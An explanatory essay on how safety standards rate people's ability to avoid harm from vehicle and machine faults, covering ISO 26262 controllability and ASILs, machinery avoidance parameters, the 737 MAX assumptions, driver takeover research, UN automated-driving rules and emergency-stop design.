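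The attentive driver stops with 0.2 seconds to spare. The disengaged driver's car travels 25 meters before the brakes take hold, and it hits the pedestrian at about 39 kilometers per hour. With the longer delay of 1.5 seconds, the car would reach the pedestrian before the brakes took hold.

Steering may be quicker than braking. Ellims and Monkhouse triggered motor faults that pulled a test car to one side, and estimated that drivers mostly reacted in under half a second across 89 runs. In one run the driver began to correct after about 0.2 seconds and finished after about 0.5. They attribute this speed to reflex, because the driver feels the car turn and has corrected for wind gusts many times before. A driver acting on reflex skips most of the understanding and deciding, but reflex works best when the driver is already holding the wheel. Volpe cites a study in which disengaged drivers took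 about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration warned them, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

The pedestrian who is watching the road can step back in time without any help from the car, so the system response is zero. A blind pedestrian or someone in a wheelchair would need a separate column, as would a cyclist in the next lane, whom the driver could hit by steering away from the curb.

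Each total describes one imagined person, but real people vary widely. Ellims and Monkhouse cite braking reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds. An assessor therefore needs to know what share of people would finish the chain within the time budget, and controllability classes are based on that share.

### Controllability classes in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), sorts hazardous events into four controllability classes. The percentages for these classes come from an annex to Part 3, and the annex is guidance, not a requirement.

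| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

C3 covers every case in which less than 90 percent of people can avoid the harm. An engineer who raises that share from 40 to 80 percent has prevented a lot of injuries, but the class stays the same. The classes also don't account for partial success. The disengaged driver in the example slows the car from 50 to 39 kilometers per hour, which may save the pedestrian's life but still counts as a failure because the car hits the pedestrian. Ellims and Monkhouse point out that ISO 26262 has no concept of partial control, although drivers often make an accident less severe.

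The class can also depend on which people the assessor includes. Suppose that 96 percent of attentive drivers would avoid hitting the pedestrian, but only 20 percent of disengaged drivers would. The event is C2 if the assessor includes only attentive drivers. If the assessor includes one disengaged driver in every ten, the share falls to 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 20 = 88.4 percent, and the event becomes C3.

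Now suppose the assessor also counts the pedestrian, who gets clear in half of the cases where the driver fails. That adds half of the remaining 11.6 percent, for a total of 94.2 percent, and the event is C2 again. ISO 26262 allows assessors to count people outside the vehicle, so this is legitimate if the evidence supports it. But the calculation assumes that the pedestrian's chances are just as good when the driver has failed, which is hard to test. (All the percentages in this example are invented.)

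In Level 2 automation, software steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Volpe's analysts rated each Level 2 hazard twice, once for an engaged driver and once for a disengaged one, instead of averaging over the two. They treated disengagement as foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer couldn't dismiss it by pointing to the instructions. They assigned C3 to every hazard at Levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle drives itself and may have no steering wheel or pedals.

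### From controllability to the ASIL

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) sets how rigorously developers have to design, check and test the parts of a vehicle that could cause a hazard. It runs from A, the least strict, to D. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. To find the level, the assessor combines the controllability class with two other ratings:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the person may not survive.
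- Exposure runs from E0, an incredible situation, to E4, one with a high probability.

ISO 26262 uses a table to combine the classes for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3) into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower sum gives QM (quality management) instead of an ASIL. One step in controllability therefore changes the result as much as one step in severity or exposure.

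The worst combination is S3 and E4, a potentially fatal event in a common situation:

- With C3, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.
- With C2, the sum is 9, which gives ASIL C.
- With C1, the sum is 8, which gives ASIL B.

A hazardous event rated C0 needs no ASIL, so changing a rating from C1 to C0 can remove more protection than any other single step.

In the street example, the pedestrian could die and cars spend much of their time on city streets, so S3 and E4 are reasonable. The rating is then either ASIL D or ASIL C, depending on the disputed question of whether to count the pedestrian's reaction. One practical consequence is that the target for random hardware failures is ten times stricter for ASIL D than for ASIL C.

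An assessor repeats the calculation for every driving situation and gives the hazard the strictest resulting level. A safety goal that covers several hazards gets the strictest level among them. These rules stop a manufacturer from averaging a bad case with milder ones, but only if the assessment includes the bad case.

Ellims and Monkhouse argue that controllability is the only one of the three ratings that developers can do much to change. Speed and collision geometry largely determine severity, and developers can count how often a situation arises but rarely change it. The two engineers used controllability to set a design limit, under which a motor fault should not push the car beyond the edge of its lane. This limit on unwanted turning agreed with an earlier study of what drivers could correct. In the engineers' own tests, the vehicle reached the limit at a fault torque of 600 newton-meters.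 Keeping faults below such a limit makes it easier to avoid harm from the hazard, so the hazard deserves a lower rating.

Developers can also get a lower rating by changing only how they argue for it. Ellims and Monkhouse warn about "salami slicing" in the exposure rating, where an assessor divides situations so finely that each one looks rare. Assessors can abuse the controllability rating in the same way, since they can always assume a more alert driver.

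### Avoidance in the machinery standards

Standards for industrial machinery also let assessors consider whether people could avoid harm. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, has a parameter P with two values. P1 means people can avoid the hazard or limit the harm under specific conditions, and P2 means they can hardly do either.

Since 2023, assessors have had five factors to help them choose a rating. *EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz, lists the factors and their possible scores.

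| Factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the machine | Specialist | Layperson | – |
| Speed of the dangerous part | Low or very low | Medium | High |
| Physical possibility of avoiding the hazard | At least 50% of cases | Less than 50% of cases | Impossible |
| Possibility of sensing the hazard | At least 50% of cases | Less than 50% of cases | Impossible |
| Complexity of the operations | Low, or no interaction | Medium to high | – |

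A single C, or three or more Bs, gives P2. Two Bs leave the decision to the assessor, and fewer give P1. Only speed, room to escape and perceptibility can be rated C. The *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), explains that each of these three is enough to justify P2 on its own. This is sensible because training doesn't help a worker who cannot see the hazard or has nowhere to go.

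The 50 percent marks are much more lenient than the thresholds in ISO 26262. Suppose a specialist working with a slow, simple machine senses the hazard in half of the cases and can get clear in half of those. The specialist avoids harm in only a quarter of cases, but every factor scores an A and the result is P1. On a road, the same share would fall well within C3. Sensing the hazard and getting clear may not be independent in practice, so the true share could be higher, but an engineer still cannot convert P1 into C1 or C2.

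The choice of P changes the required performance level by one step on a scale from a to e. For a serious injury with frequent exposure, P2 requires level e and P1 requires level d. According to Lundteigen's university course text *Safety of Machinery*, level e requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours on average, while level d permits up to ten times as many.

IEC 62061, the alternative standard for machine controls, uses points. According to Pilz's *IEC 62061*, the assessor scores avoidance as 5 if it is impossible, 3 if people can rarely avoid the harm and 1 if they probably can. The assessor adds this score to those for frequency of exposure and probability of the event, then uses the total and the severity to look up a safety integrity level (SIL).

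Pilz gives the example of a hazard with severity 3, frequency 4, probability 5 and avoidance 5. The total is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, which requires SIL 3, the strictest level on that scale. If the assessor decides instead that people will probably avoid the harm, the total falls to 10 and only SIL 1 is required. That change in the avoidance rating alone makes the permitted rate of dangerous failures a hundred times higher.

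All three standards thus set lower requirements for the machine when people are expected to avoid harm by reacting. ISO 26262 ties that judgment to a measurable share of people. The 2023 factors in ISO 13849-1 are easier to apply to a new machine because an assessor can inspect its speed and the space around it. IEC 62061 gives the least guidance on making the judgment, and in the example one judgment changes the result by two levels.

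### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared what Boeing had expected pilots to do with what the crews did.

The aircraft had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. A wrong reading from either of two sensors could trigger it. If the pilots countered the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

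Aviation does not use ISO 26262, but its assessments also depend on people's expected reactions. Consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing used four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal control movements, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
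- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the increased forces on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorized.

On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major," which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic." A more serious classification would have brought stricter safety requirements for the supporting systems, and a design that let one faulty sensor push the nose down might not have met them.

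Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabilizer's movement and its direct effects, not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off the stick shaker, which warns of an impending stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, the crews had to make sense of several signals that pointed to different checklists.

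The three crews who faced the failure each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain switched off the electric trim after several unwanted movements, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. That crew landed safely. The next day's crew left the electric trim on. They countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements.

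The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches soon after the second movement, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was working again, which suggests that the switches were no longer set to cutout. Five seconds after the pilots last used the electric trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

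All three crews noticed that something was wrong and acted against it. The weak points in the time chain were understanding the cause and, for the Ethiopian crew, how the aircraft responded after they took the expected step. A test that measured only how fast pilots pulled back on the controls would have revealed neither problem.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, spoke of "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers should consider every alert that could accompany a failure and that the FAA should develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found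 no available method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design.

Three flights are too few to estimate what share of crews would have coped, and the NTSB based its findings on preliminary information. An assessor can still apply the lesson without that estimate. If the steering fault in the street example also sets off three dashboard warnings, a test without those warnings doesn't show how drivers would respond to the actual fault. The attentive driver has only 0.2 seconds to spare, and reading one warning could take that long.

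### Whether people should count at all

The 737 MAX suggests a more radical objection, that people should not count as a safety measure at all. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, partly supports this view. According to Lundteigen's summary, it ranks measures in the same order as Guide 51, with safe design first and warnings and training last. A favorable avoidance rating seems to reverse this order, since it lowers the requirements for protective devices by relying on people to avoid the harm.

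Defenders of the rating can reply that it describes the hazard and does not count as a safeguard. People are less likely to be hurt by a robot that approaches at walking pace in plain view than by one that swings out from behind a panel. If assessors had to treat both as unavoidable, designers would get no better rating for slowing a robot down or making its movements visible. ISO 12100 itself, like Guide 51, includes the possibility of avoiding harm among the factors that determine risk.

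This reply is convincing when people can avoid harm because of the hazard's own features, such as low speed. It is weaker when they need a warning, a memorized procedure or special training, because those safeguards can fail like any others. An assessor double-counts an alarm by using it both to justify a C1 rating and to meet the resulting ASIL.

The objection also matters because percentages don't show which people fail to avoid the harm. A C1 rating allows up to 1 percent of people to fail, and C2 up to 10 percent. These failures are not spread evenly, because some people will fail nearly every time if they are blind, move slowly or are very young. A C2 rating can therefore be accurate for the population while the hazard is uncontrollable for a pedestrian who uses a wheelchair.

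It is probably best to let the rating reflect people's ability to avoid harm, but to start from the worst rating and improve it only on evidence from people in realistic conditions. Volpe's C3 rating for driverless vehicles follows this approach. The approach costs manufacturers more, especially for new products that nobody has tested yet. But overestimating people's ability to avoid harm is worse, because careful engineering cannot correct that mistake. Ellims and Monkhouse argue that if the safety requirements do not match how drivers react, the system is unsafe even when its developers follow the strictest process perfectly.

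### A proposal for driverless vehicles

Rating every hazard in a driverless vehicle C3 is safe but crude, because a vehicle with an excellent backup system gets the same rating as one with none. In June 2026, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues proposed dividing controllability into two parts that engineers could measure (*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*).

Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving software to a backup that brings it to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval. That interval is how long a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event. The classes run from T0, where a backup takes over without interruption, to T3, where there is no workable backup. A T1 vehicle might reach the shoulder, while a T2 vehicle might only be able to stop in its lane.

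Engineers would base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval for the backup's success rate, so a few successful tests would not be enough for a good class. They would also compare the designed class with the one the vehicle achieves in a given setting. For example, a vehicle designed to pull over has a designed class of T1 but may achieve only T2 in roadworks where barriers block the shoulder.

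Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to their own response. The proposal measures it in four ways:

- how well the vehicle's motion fits what people expect in that setting
- how clearly the motion shows where the vehicle is going
- whether its signals agree with its motion
- how often it brakes or swerves abruptly for no visible reason

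The worst of the four results sets the class, from P0 to P3.

For the second measure, the vehicle's next move has to become clear early enough before the other person's decision point for that person to respond. In the street example, the pedestrian's time budget sets this deadline. The pedestrian has to start stepping back about 1.7 seconds after the fault begins and needs 1.1 seconds before that to notice, understand and decide, so the car's path has to be clear within about 0.6 seconds of the fault's start.

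Shinde and colleagues combine the two parts by taking the number of the T class, adding 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3, and capping the result at 3. A vehicle with T1 and P2 therefore gets 1 + 1 = 2, or C2. They present this rule as an illustration because nobody has calibrated it against data on hazardous events. They also list an alternative, which is to take the worse of the two classes.

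Under the additive rule, a vehicle with a perfect backup and the worst predictability scores 0 + 2 = 2, so it counts as normally controllable even though the people around it cannot anticipate what it will do. Taking the worse class instead gives C3, which is a better rating for a pedestrian.

The proposal also starts from a narrower definition than the standard's own. Shinde and colleagues quote ISO 26262 as defining controllability through the "timely reactions of the driver," but CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), an EU-funded glossary, quotes the same 2018 edition as referring to "the persons involved." Although controllability has no meaning without a driver under the narrower wording, the broader wording already covers pedestrians, so predictability is a way to measure something assessors should already have been considering.

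Transferability departs further from user controllability because it measures what the vehicle can do rather than what any person can do. A vehicle with T0 and P0 would get C0, "controllable in general," even if its passengers had no controls. The rating may describe the risk fairly, but it would be wrong to present it as evidence of user controllability.

Shinde and colleagues include safeguards against misuse. Engineers may not count a backup both toward controllability and as a measure that meets the ASIL, unless the backup was part of the system's original definition. The combined rating is also meant to supplement the official one, not to justify a lower ASIL. This is hard to reconcile with their plan to report it in the controllability column of the ASIL calculation, where a lower class goes with a lower ASIL. A standards committee that adopted the combined rating would have to decide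 which use it intended. ISO has marked Part 3 of the 2018 edition for revision, so a committee may have the opportunity to do this.

### Language models and automated decisions

None of the standards described here has an established scale like C0 to C3 for language models or for automated decisions about people. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for safety software that uses AI.

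An assessor can still use the time chain. Suppose a payment assistant sends money to the wrong approved account, the bank lets the user cancel within 30 minutes, and the user checks the account once a day. If payments go out at random times, the user sees only about 2 percent of wrong payments in time to cancel (30 minutes out of 24 hours). A message at the moment of payment would help far more than a faster cancel button, provided the user reads it.

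The rest of the ISO 26262 method is harder to transfer. Its severity classes cover only injuries, and its percentages come from a setting where most people involved are licensed drivers reacting to physical events they can see or feel. A loan applicant may have weeks to object to a decision but never learn that a model made it, and so never start to respond.

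## Designing overrides for vehicles and machines

Designers can improve a system's controllability rating by giving someone an override that works within the time budget. They have to decide where to put the control points, how the system will show its state, warn people, hand over control and confirm who has it, and what it will do if nobody responds. Each choice limits the next. For instance, a warning is useless to someone who can't reach a control point.

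Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 130 kilometers per hour while the driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. The software cannot handle the roadworks ahead, so the driver has to take over.

### How control changes hands

ISO/IEC TS 8200 divides a transfer of control into engagement, in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement, in which a controller releases them. When a driver takes over from software, the driver engages by taking the wheel and pedals, and the software disengages when it stops acting on them. Using the controls is not part of the transfer, so a driver can complete it and still do nothing to avoid roadworks ahead. A record of successful transfers is therefore weak evidence of whether people avoided the hazard.

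Engagement and disengagement can also happen at the wrong moments. Nobody is steering if the software stops before the driver takes over, and if the driver starts steering too early, the two may turn the wheel in different directions. TS 8200 warns of uncertainty on both sides of a transfer and says designers should remove, minimize or mitigate it. The software may be unable to detect whether the driver has understood the situation, and the driver may not know whether the software is still steering.

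The specification counts effects on the surroundings as part of the cost of control, along with time and other resources. Handing control to the driver of a moving car mainly uses up distance, because the car keeps traveling while the driver puts down a drink and looks up. If a hazard is one second away, the handover would take too much distance, so the car has to brake by itself.

### Choosing the control points and showing the state

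Designers can build dedicated controls for intervening, such as an emergency stop button, or rely on controls that people already use, such as a brake pedal. TS 8200 allows both. Familiar controls suit emergencies because a startled driver will brake without searching for a button. But people also touch them by accident, and a knee against the steering wheel can register as an attempt to take over.

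A forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the main international rules for vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. Under the regulation, a driver can override the steering by turning the wheel, but only with more than a set force for a set time. The off switch must also guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press.

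Newer UN rules on automated driving go further. Safeguards against foreseeable misuse can include disabling the manual controls while the system drives, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts. This would keep a child from steering a driverless shuttle, but it would also block a competent adult who has seen something the sensors missed. The designer should therefore provide another way to intervene, such as a button for requesting a stop.

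The controller then needs to know the system's state. TS 8200 lists three ways to observe it: requesting information, receiving signals and watching what the system physically does. Of these, a driver watching a film will probably notice only a signal. By the time the car's movement reveals a problem, much of the time available to take over may be gone. The display should also show what the driver needs to do in the current mode. "Automation on" is a poor message in a car where one mode allows films and another requires the driver to watch the road.

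People outside a car have no dashboard to show them whether it is driving itself. Japan has proposed a lamp that would show this, and cites surveys in four countries in which about 70 percent of respondents supported making the difference visible, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Public support is weak evidence that the lamp would improve safety, because a lamp helps a pedestrian avoid harm only if it changes what the pedestrian expects the car to do, and the surveys did not test that.

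### Warning the driver and confirming the handover

Regulation 157 uses the term "transition demand" for the car's request that the driver take over. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. Within four seconds of the demand, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. UNECE explains that the car must also suspend displays used for other activities, such as watching a film, as soon as it issues the demand.

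The car then has to confirm that the driver has taken over. Regulation 157 requires designers to ensure that the driver is steering when the system switches off, for instance by checking for hands on the wheel. Hands on the wheel are easy to detect, but they don't show that the driver has looked at the road.

In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organization, proposed stricter handover requirements for the newer UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the driver would have to be physically able to operate the controls, look at the areas that matter for driving and respond appropriately to the handover. The system would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the driver took over, and could increase them again if the car became unsafe.

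A gradual handover avoids a sudden loss of steering, but it creates a few seconds in which the driver and the software are both partly in control. A crash investigator would need to know who was responsible at each moment. Designers can reduce the software's steering force gradually and still set a single point at which responsibility passes to the driver. The car should announce that point to the driver and record it.

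The new rules already require some confirmation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes a draft clause requiring "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when someone tries to switch the system on. Without that feedback, a driver may wrongly believe the system is on and stop steering.

### Ten seconds at 130 kilometers per hour

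If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, Regulation 157 requires the car to perform a minimum risk maneuver, slowing down and stopping by itself. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting, but it can start at once after a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared, about half the deceleration possible in a hard stop on dry asphalt.

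A car traveling at 130 kilometers per hour covers 36.1 meters per second (130 ÷ 3.6), or 361 meters in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 meters per second squared takes another nine seconds and 163 meters.

| Seconds after the demand | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car asks the driver to take over and suspends the film | 0 m |
| 4 | The warning has to be stronger by now and include vibration | 144 m |
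| 10 | The car can start to stop itself | 361 m |
| 19 | The car comes to rest | 524 m |

The car therefore needs more than half a kilometer of road that it can still handle. It can have that distance before roadworks marked on a map, but not when a ladder falls off a truck 80 meters ahead. When a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 requires the system to brake or steer by itself, even during a handover. The ten seconds give the driver time to take over while the car still has the situation under control.

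The distance also grows with the permitted speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendments that raised the maximum to 130 kilometers per hour. At the original limit of 60, a vehicle traveled only 167 meters in the same ten seconds.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover times for years, mostly in driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that drivers took about 3 seconds on average to respond to a request to take control. They also had 26 people drive a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

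At 130 kilometers per hour, the median driver who had been reading would cover about 219 meters before taking control. The slowest driver would take control only after the car in the table had stopped. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to hurry, so this does not show that such a driver would fail in an emergency. But Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

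*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that their mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that required them to look away. Studies with longer average times also had a wider spread, so some drivers can be very slow even when the average seems acceptable.

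Practice during experiments could make the measured takeover times shorter than they would be on real roads, even though most studies used people who had little experience with automation. Drivers in an experiment may face several takeovers in an hour, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without one.

Drivers can respond quickly but still take over badly. Weaver and DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022) examined both the timing and quality of takeovers across 51 experiments. Drivers performed worse when they had been doing another activity, especially one that used the same senses or hands as driving. There was only weak evidence that having less time to take over impaired performance. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference in the forms the studies had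 tried.

These findings support suspending the film but give little support to adding a detailed explanation of the roadworks to the dashboard. It is unclear whether ten seconds is enough. It is well above the averages, but several of the drivers who matter most in a safety assessment are among the slowest, and drivers can take the wheel long before they fully understand the traffic.

### Drivers who have to keep watching

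UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which UNECE places at Level 2, so the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching the road. These systems are not designed to let the driver stop paying attention at any point, and their override depends on the driver noticing hazards without being prompted.

Regulation 171 therefore requires the car to monitor whether the driver is looking at the road and, when the system requires it, whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the car has to warn them. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate and the car finally stops. After repeated inattention, the driver cannot use the system for the rest of the trip.

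*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), an article about industrial process control, explains why people find this kind of watching hard. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when the automation fails. But people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens, and they lose skills they no longer practice. The failures are also likely to be unusual, so operators face difficult tasks with little recent practice. Bainbridge's argument implies that operators can become less able to take over as automation becomes more reliable.

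The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a similar pattern in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The agency opened the investigation in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

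In 59 of the crashes that NHTSA examined in more detail, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered late or not at all. The agency concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

These figures show that a working brake pedal and ten seconds of visibility are sometimes not enough to prevent a crash. They can't be used to estimate the share of drivers who would fail to respond, because NHTSA looked at crashes and not at the many drives on which someone braked in time.

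Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent warnings and checks. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall in April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars. The agency was concerned, among other things, that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could reverse it. In October 2024 it began investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened an investigation into whether the system ran red lights and broke other traffic laws. NHTSA's public database lists the current stage of each case.

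### The new UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping systems on motorway-type roads. In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved broader rules for automated driving in two forms, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The second is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties voted for it on 24 June and three abstained.

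Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, starting a six-month objection period. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. A manufacturer writing a specification in December 2026 can design for the regulation but cannot yet get approval under it.

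According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the rules distinguish between driving features that can prompt a person, called the fallback user, to take over and features that must handle their own failures. Both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they were built for, and the rules call the result a mitigated risk condition.

Unlike Regulation 157, which specifies ten seconds and four seconds, the new rules leave most numbers to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that they rely more on safety management, monitoring in use and a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The flexibility suits a technology with many designs, since a number that works for a motorway car may be wrong for a slow shuttle.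 However, two approved cars could give their drivers different amounts of time to take over, and a buyer would have to read the safety case to find out why.

The five sponsors of the autumn proposals want to settle some of these choices in the text. GlobalAutoRegs lists several that affect what happens when a handover fails:

- If there is too little time for a handover, the car should stop itself instead of asking the driver to take over.
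- If the driver is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car should abandon the handover and bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.
- If the driver asked for the handover, the car may instead carry on driving, and it has to explain promptly why it did not hand over.
- A car that needs no fallback user should start handing over only if it can tell that the person is available to drive.

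The last proposal would let a car refuse a request from its user. That is reasonable if the user is asleep or drunk, but a camera can misjudge someone wearing sunglasses. A user who is not allowed to take the wheel should still be able to ask the car to stop. Otherwise, a fit driver whom the camera misjudges would have no override.

A working group was due to begin considering such changes on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* notes that guidance on interpreting the rules went to the forum's November session. China has already adopted its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a minimum risk maneuver if the fallback user fails to take over, from July 2027 for new vehicle types and a year later for all types.

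### Emergency stops on machines

The usual override for a factory robot is an emergency stop, because a worker beside it usually can't take control the way a driver can. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stop design, is written for people who may be frightened and may not understand the fault. A single action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions. Once pressed, the button stays engaged until someone resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

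Emergency stops under ISO 13850 are simpler in most respects than the overrides in the vehicle rules. The button is red, and any background behind it is yellow. Pressing it stops the machine, so nobody has to take over a task. The button latches, so its position shows that somebody has used it. But it works only if somebody notices the danger and presses it. The standard therefore treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, as Guide 51 does.

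The designer also has to decide how much each button stops. On a long production line, a button might stop one robot, one section or everything. ISO 13850 calls this the device's span of control. TS 8200 uses the phrase more broadly, to mean the control points available for a purpose. A person in danger will press the nearest button, so people need to know which machines it stops, and putting two identical buttons with different spans side by side is risky.

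Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It keeps the general requirement for emergency stops, except on hand-held machines and machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. The controls must be easy to identify, see and reach, and must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

Stopping quickly and stopping safely can require different designs. Cutting the power at once is the fastest way to stop a saw, but if a robot is holding a heavy part with an electromagnet, cutting all its power drops the part. Engineers choose between removing power immediately (stop category 0) and braking the machine under control before removing power (stop category 1). The robot might need a category 1 stop that keeps the magnet powered throughout.

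For machines whose behavior changes as they learn, the regulation also requires that people be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe, and that the machines not act outside their defined task and space of movement. For autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless tractor, a human supervisor must be able to stop and start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. But the supervisor depends on a radio link, and a person standing in front of the tractor doesn't have the remote control. A stop button on the tractor's side would help that person if they can reach it without stepping closer to the wheels.

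### How overrides fail

Investigators can recognize inattention when the hazard is visible, the controls work, and the record shows no braking or steering for several seconds, as in the Autopilot crashes. Other failures look different in the data, and investigators who assume inattention can miss them.

In mode confusion, a person acts correctly for a mode that the system is not in. As Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco in July 2013, the crew expected the automatic throttle to maintain the aircraft's speed, but an earlier action by the pilot had put the throttle into a mode that did not control speed. The aircraft flew too slowly and hit a seawall, and three passengers died. The NTSB found that the complexity of the automation had contributed to the crash. The pilots were awake and at the controls, so checking only for their presence would not have revealed the problem.

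Drivers can make the same mistake in a car that offers both supervised and unsupervised driving. After a handover, the car might switch from the unsupervised mode, which allows the driver to watch films, to the supervised mode, in which it still steers but the driver has to watch the road. Because the wheel keeps turning by itself, the driver may believe nothing has changed. The record would show a completed handover followed by no driver input. Designers can avoid this by switching off all steering assistance at the handover, or by requiring a separate action to turn on the supervised mode.

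A short gap between the alert and the harm indicates a late warning. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. When it recognized the emergency, it delayed its response by one second, a feature designed to prevent needless braking. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use it. The safety operator's inattention also contributed, as the operator had been looking at a phone.

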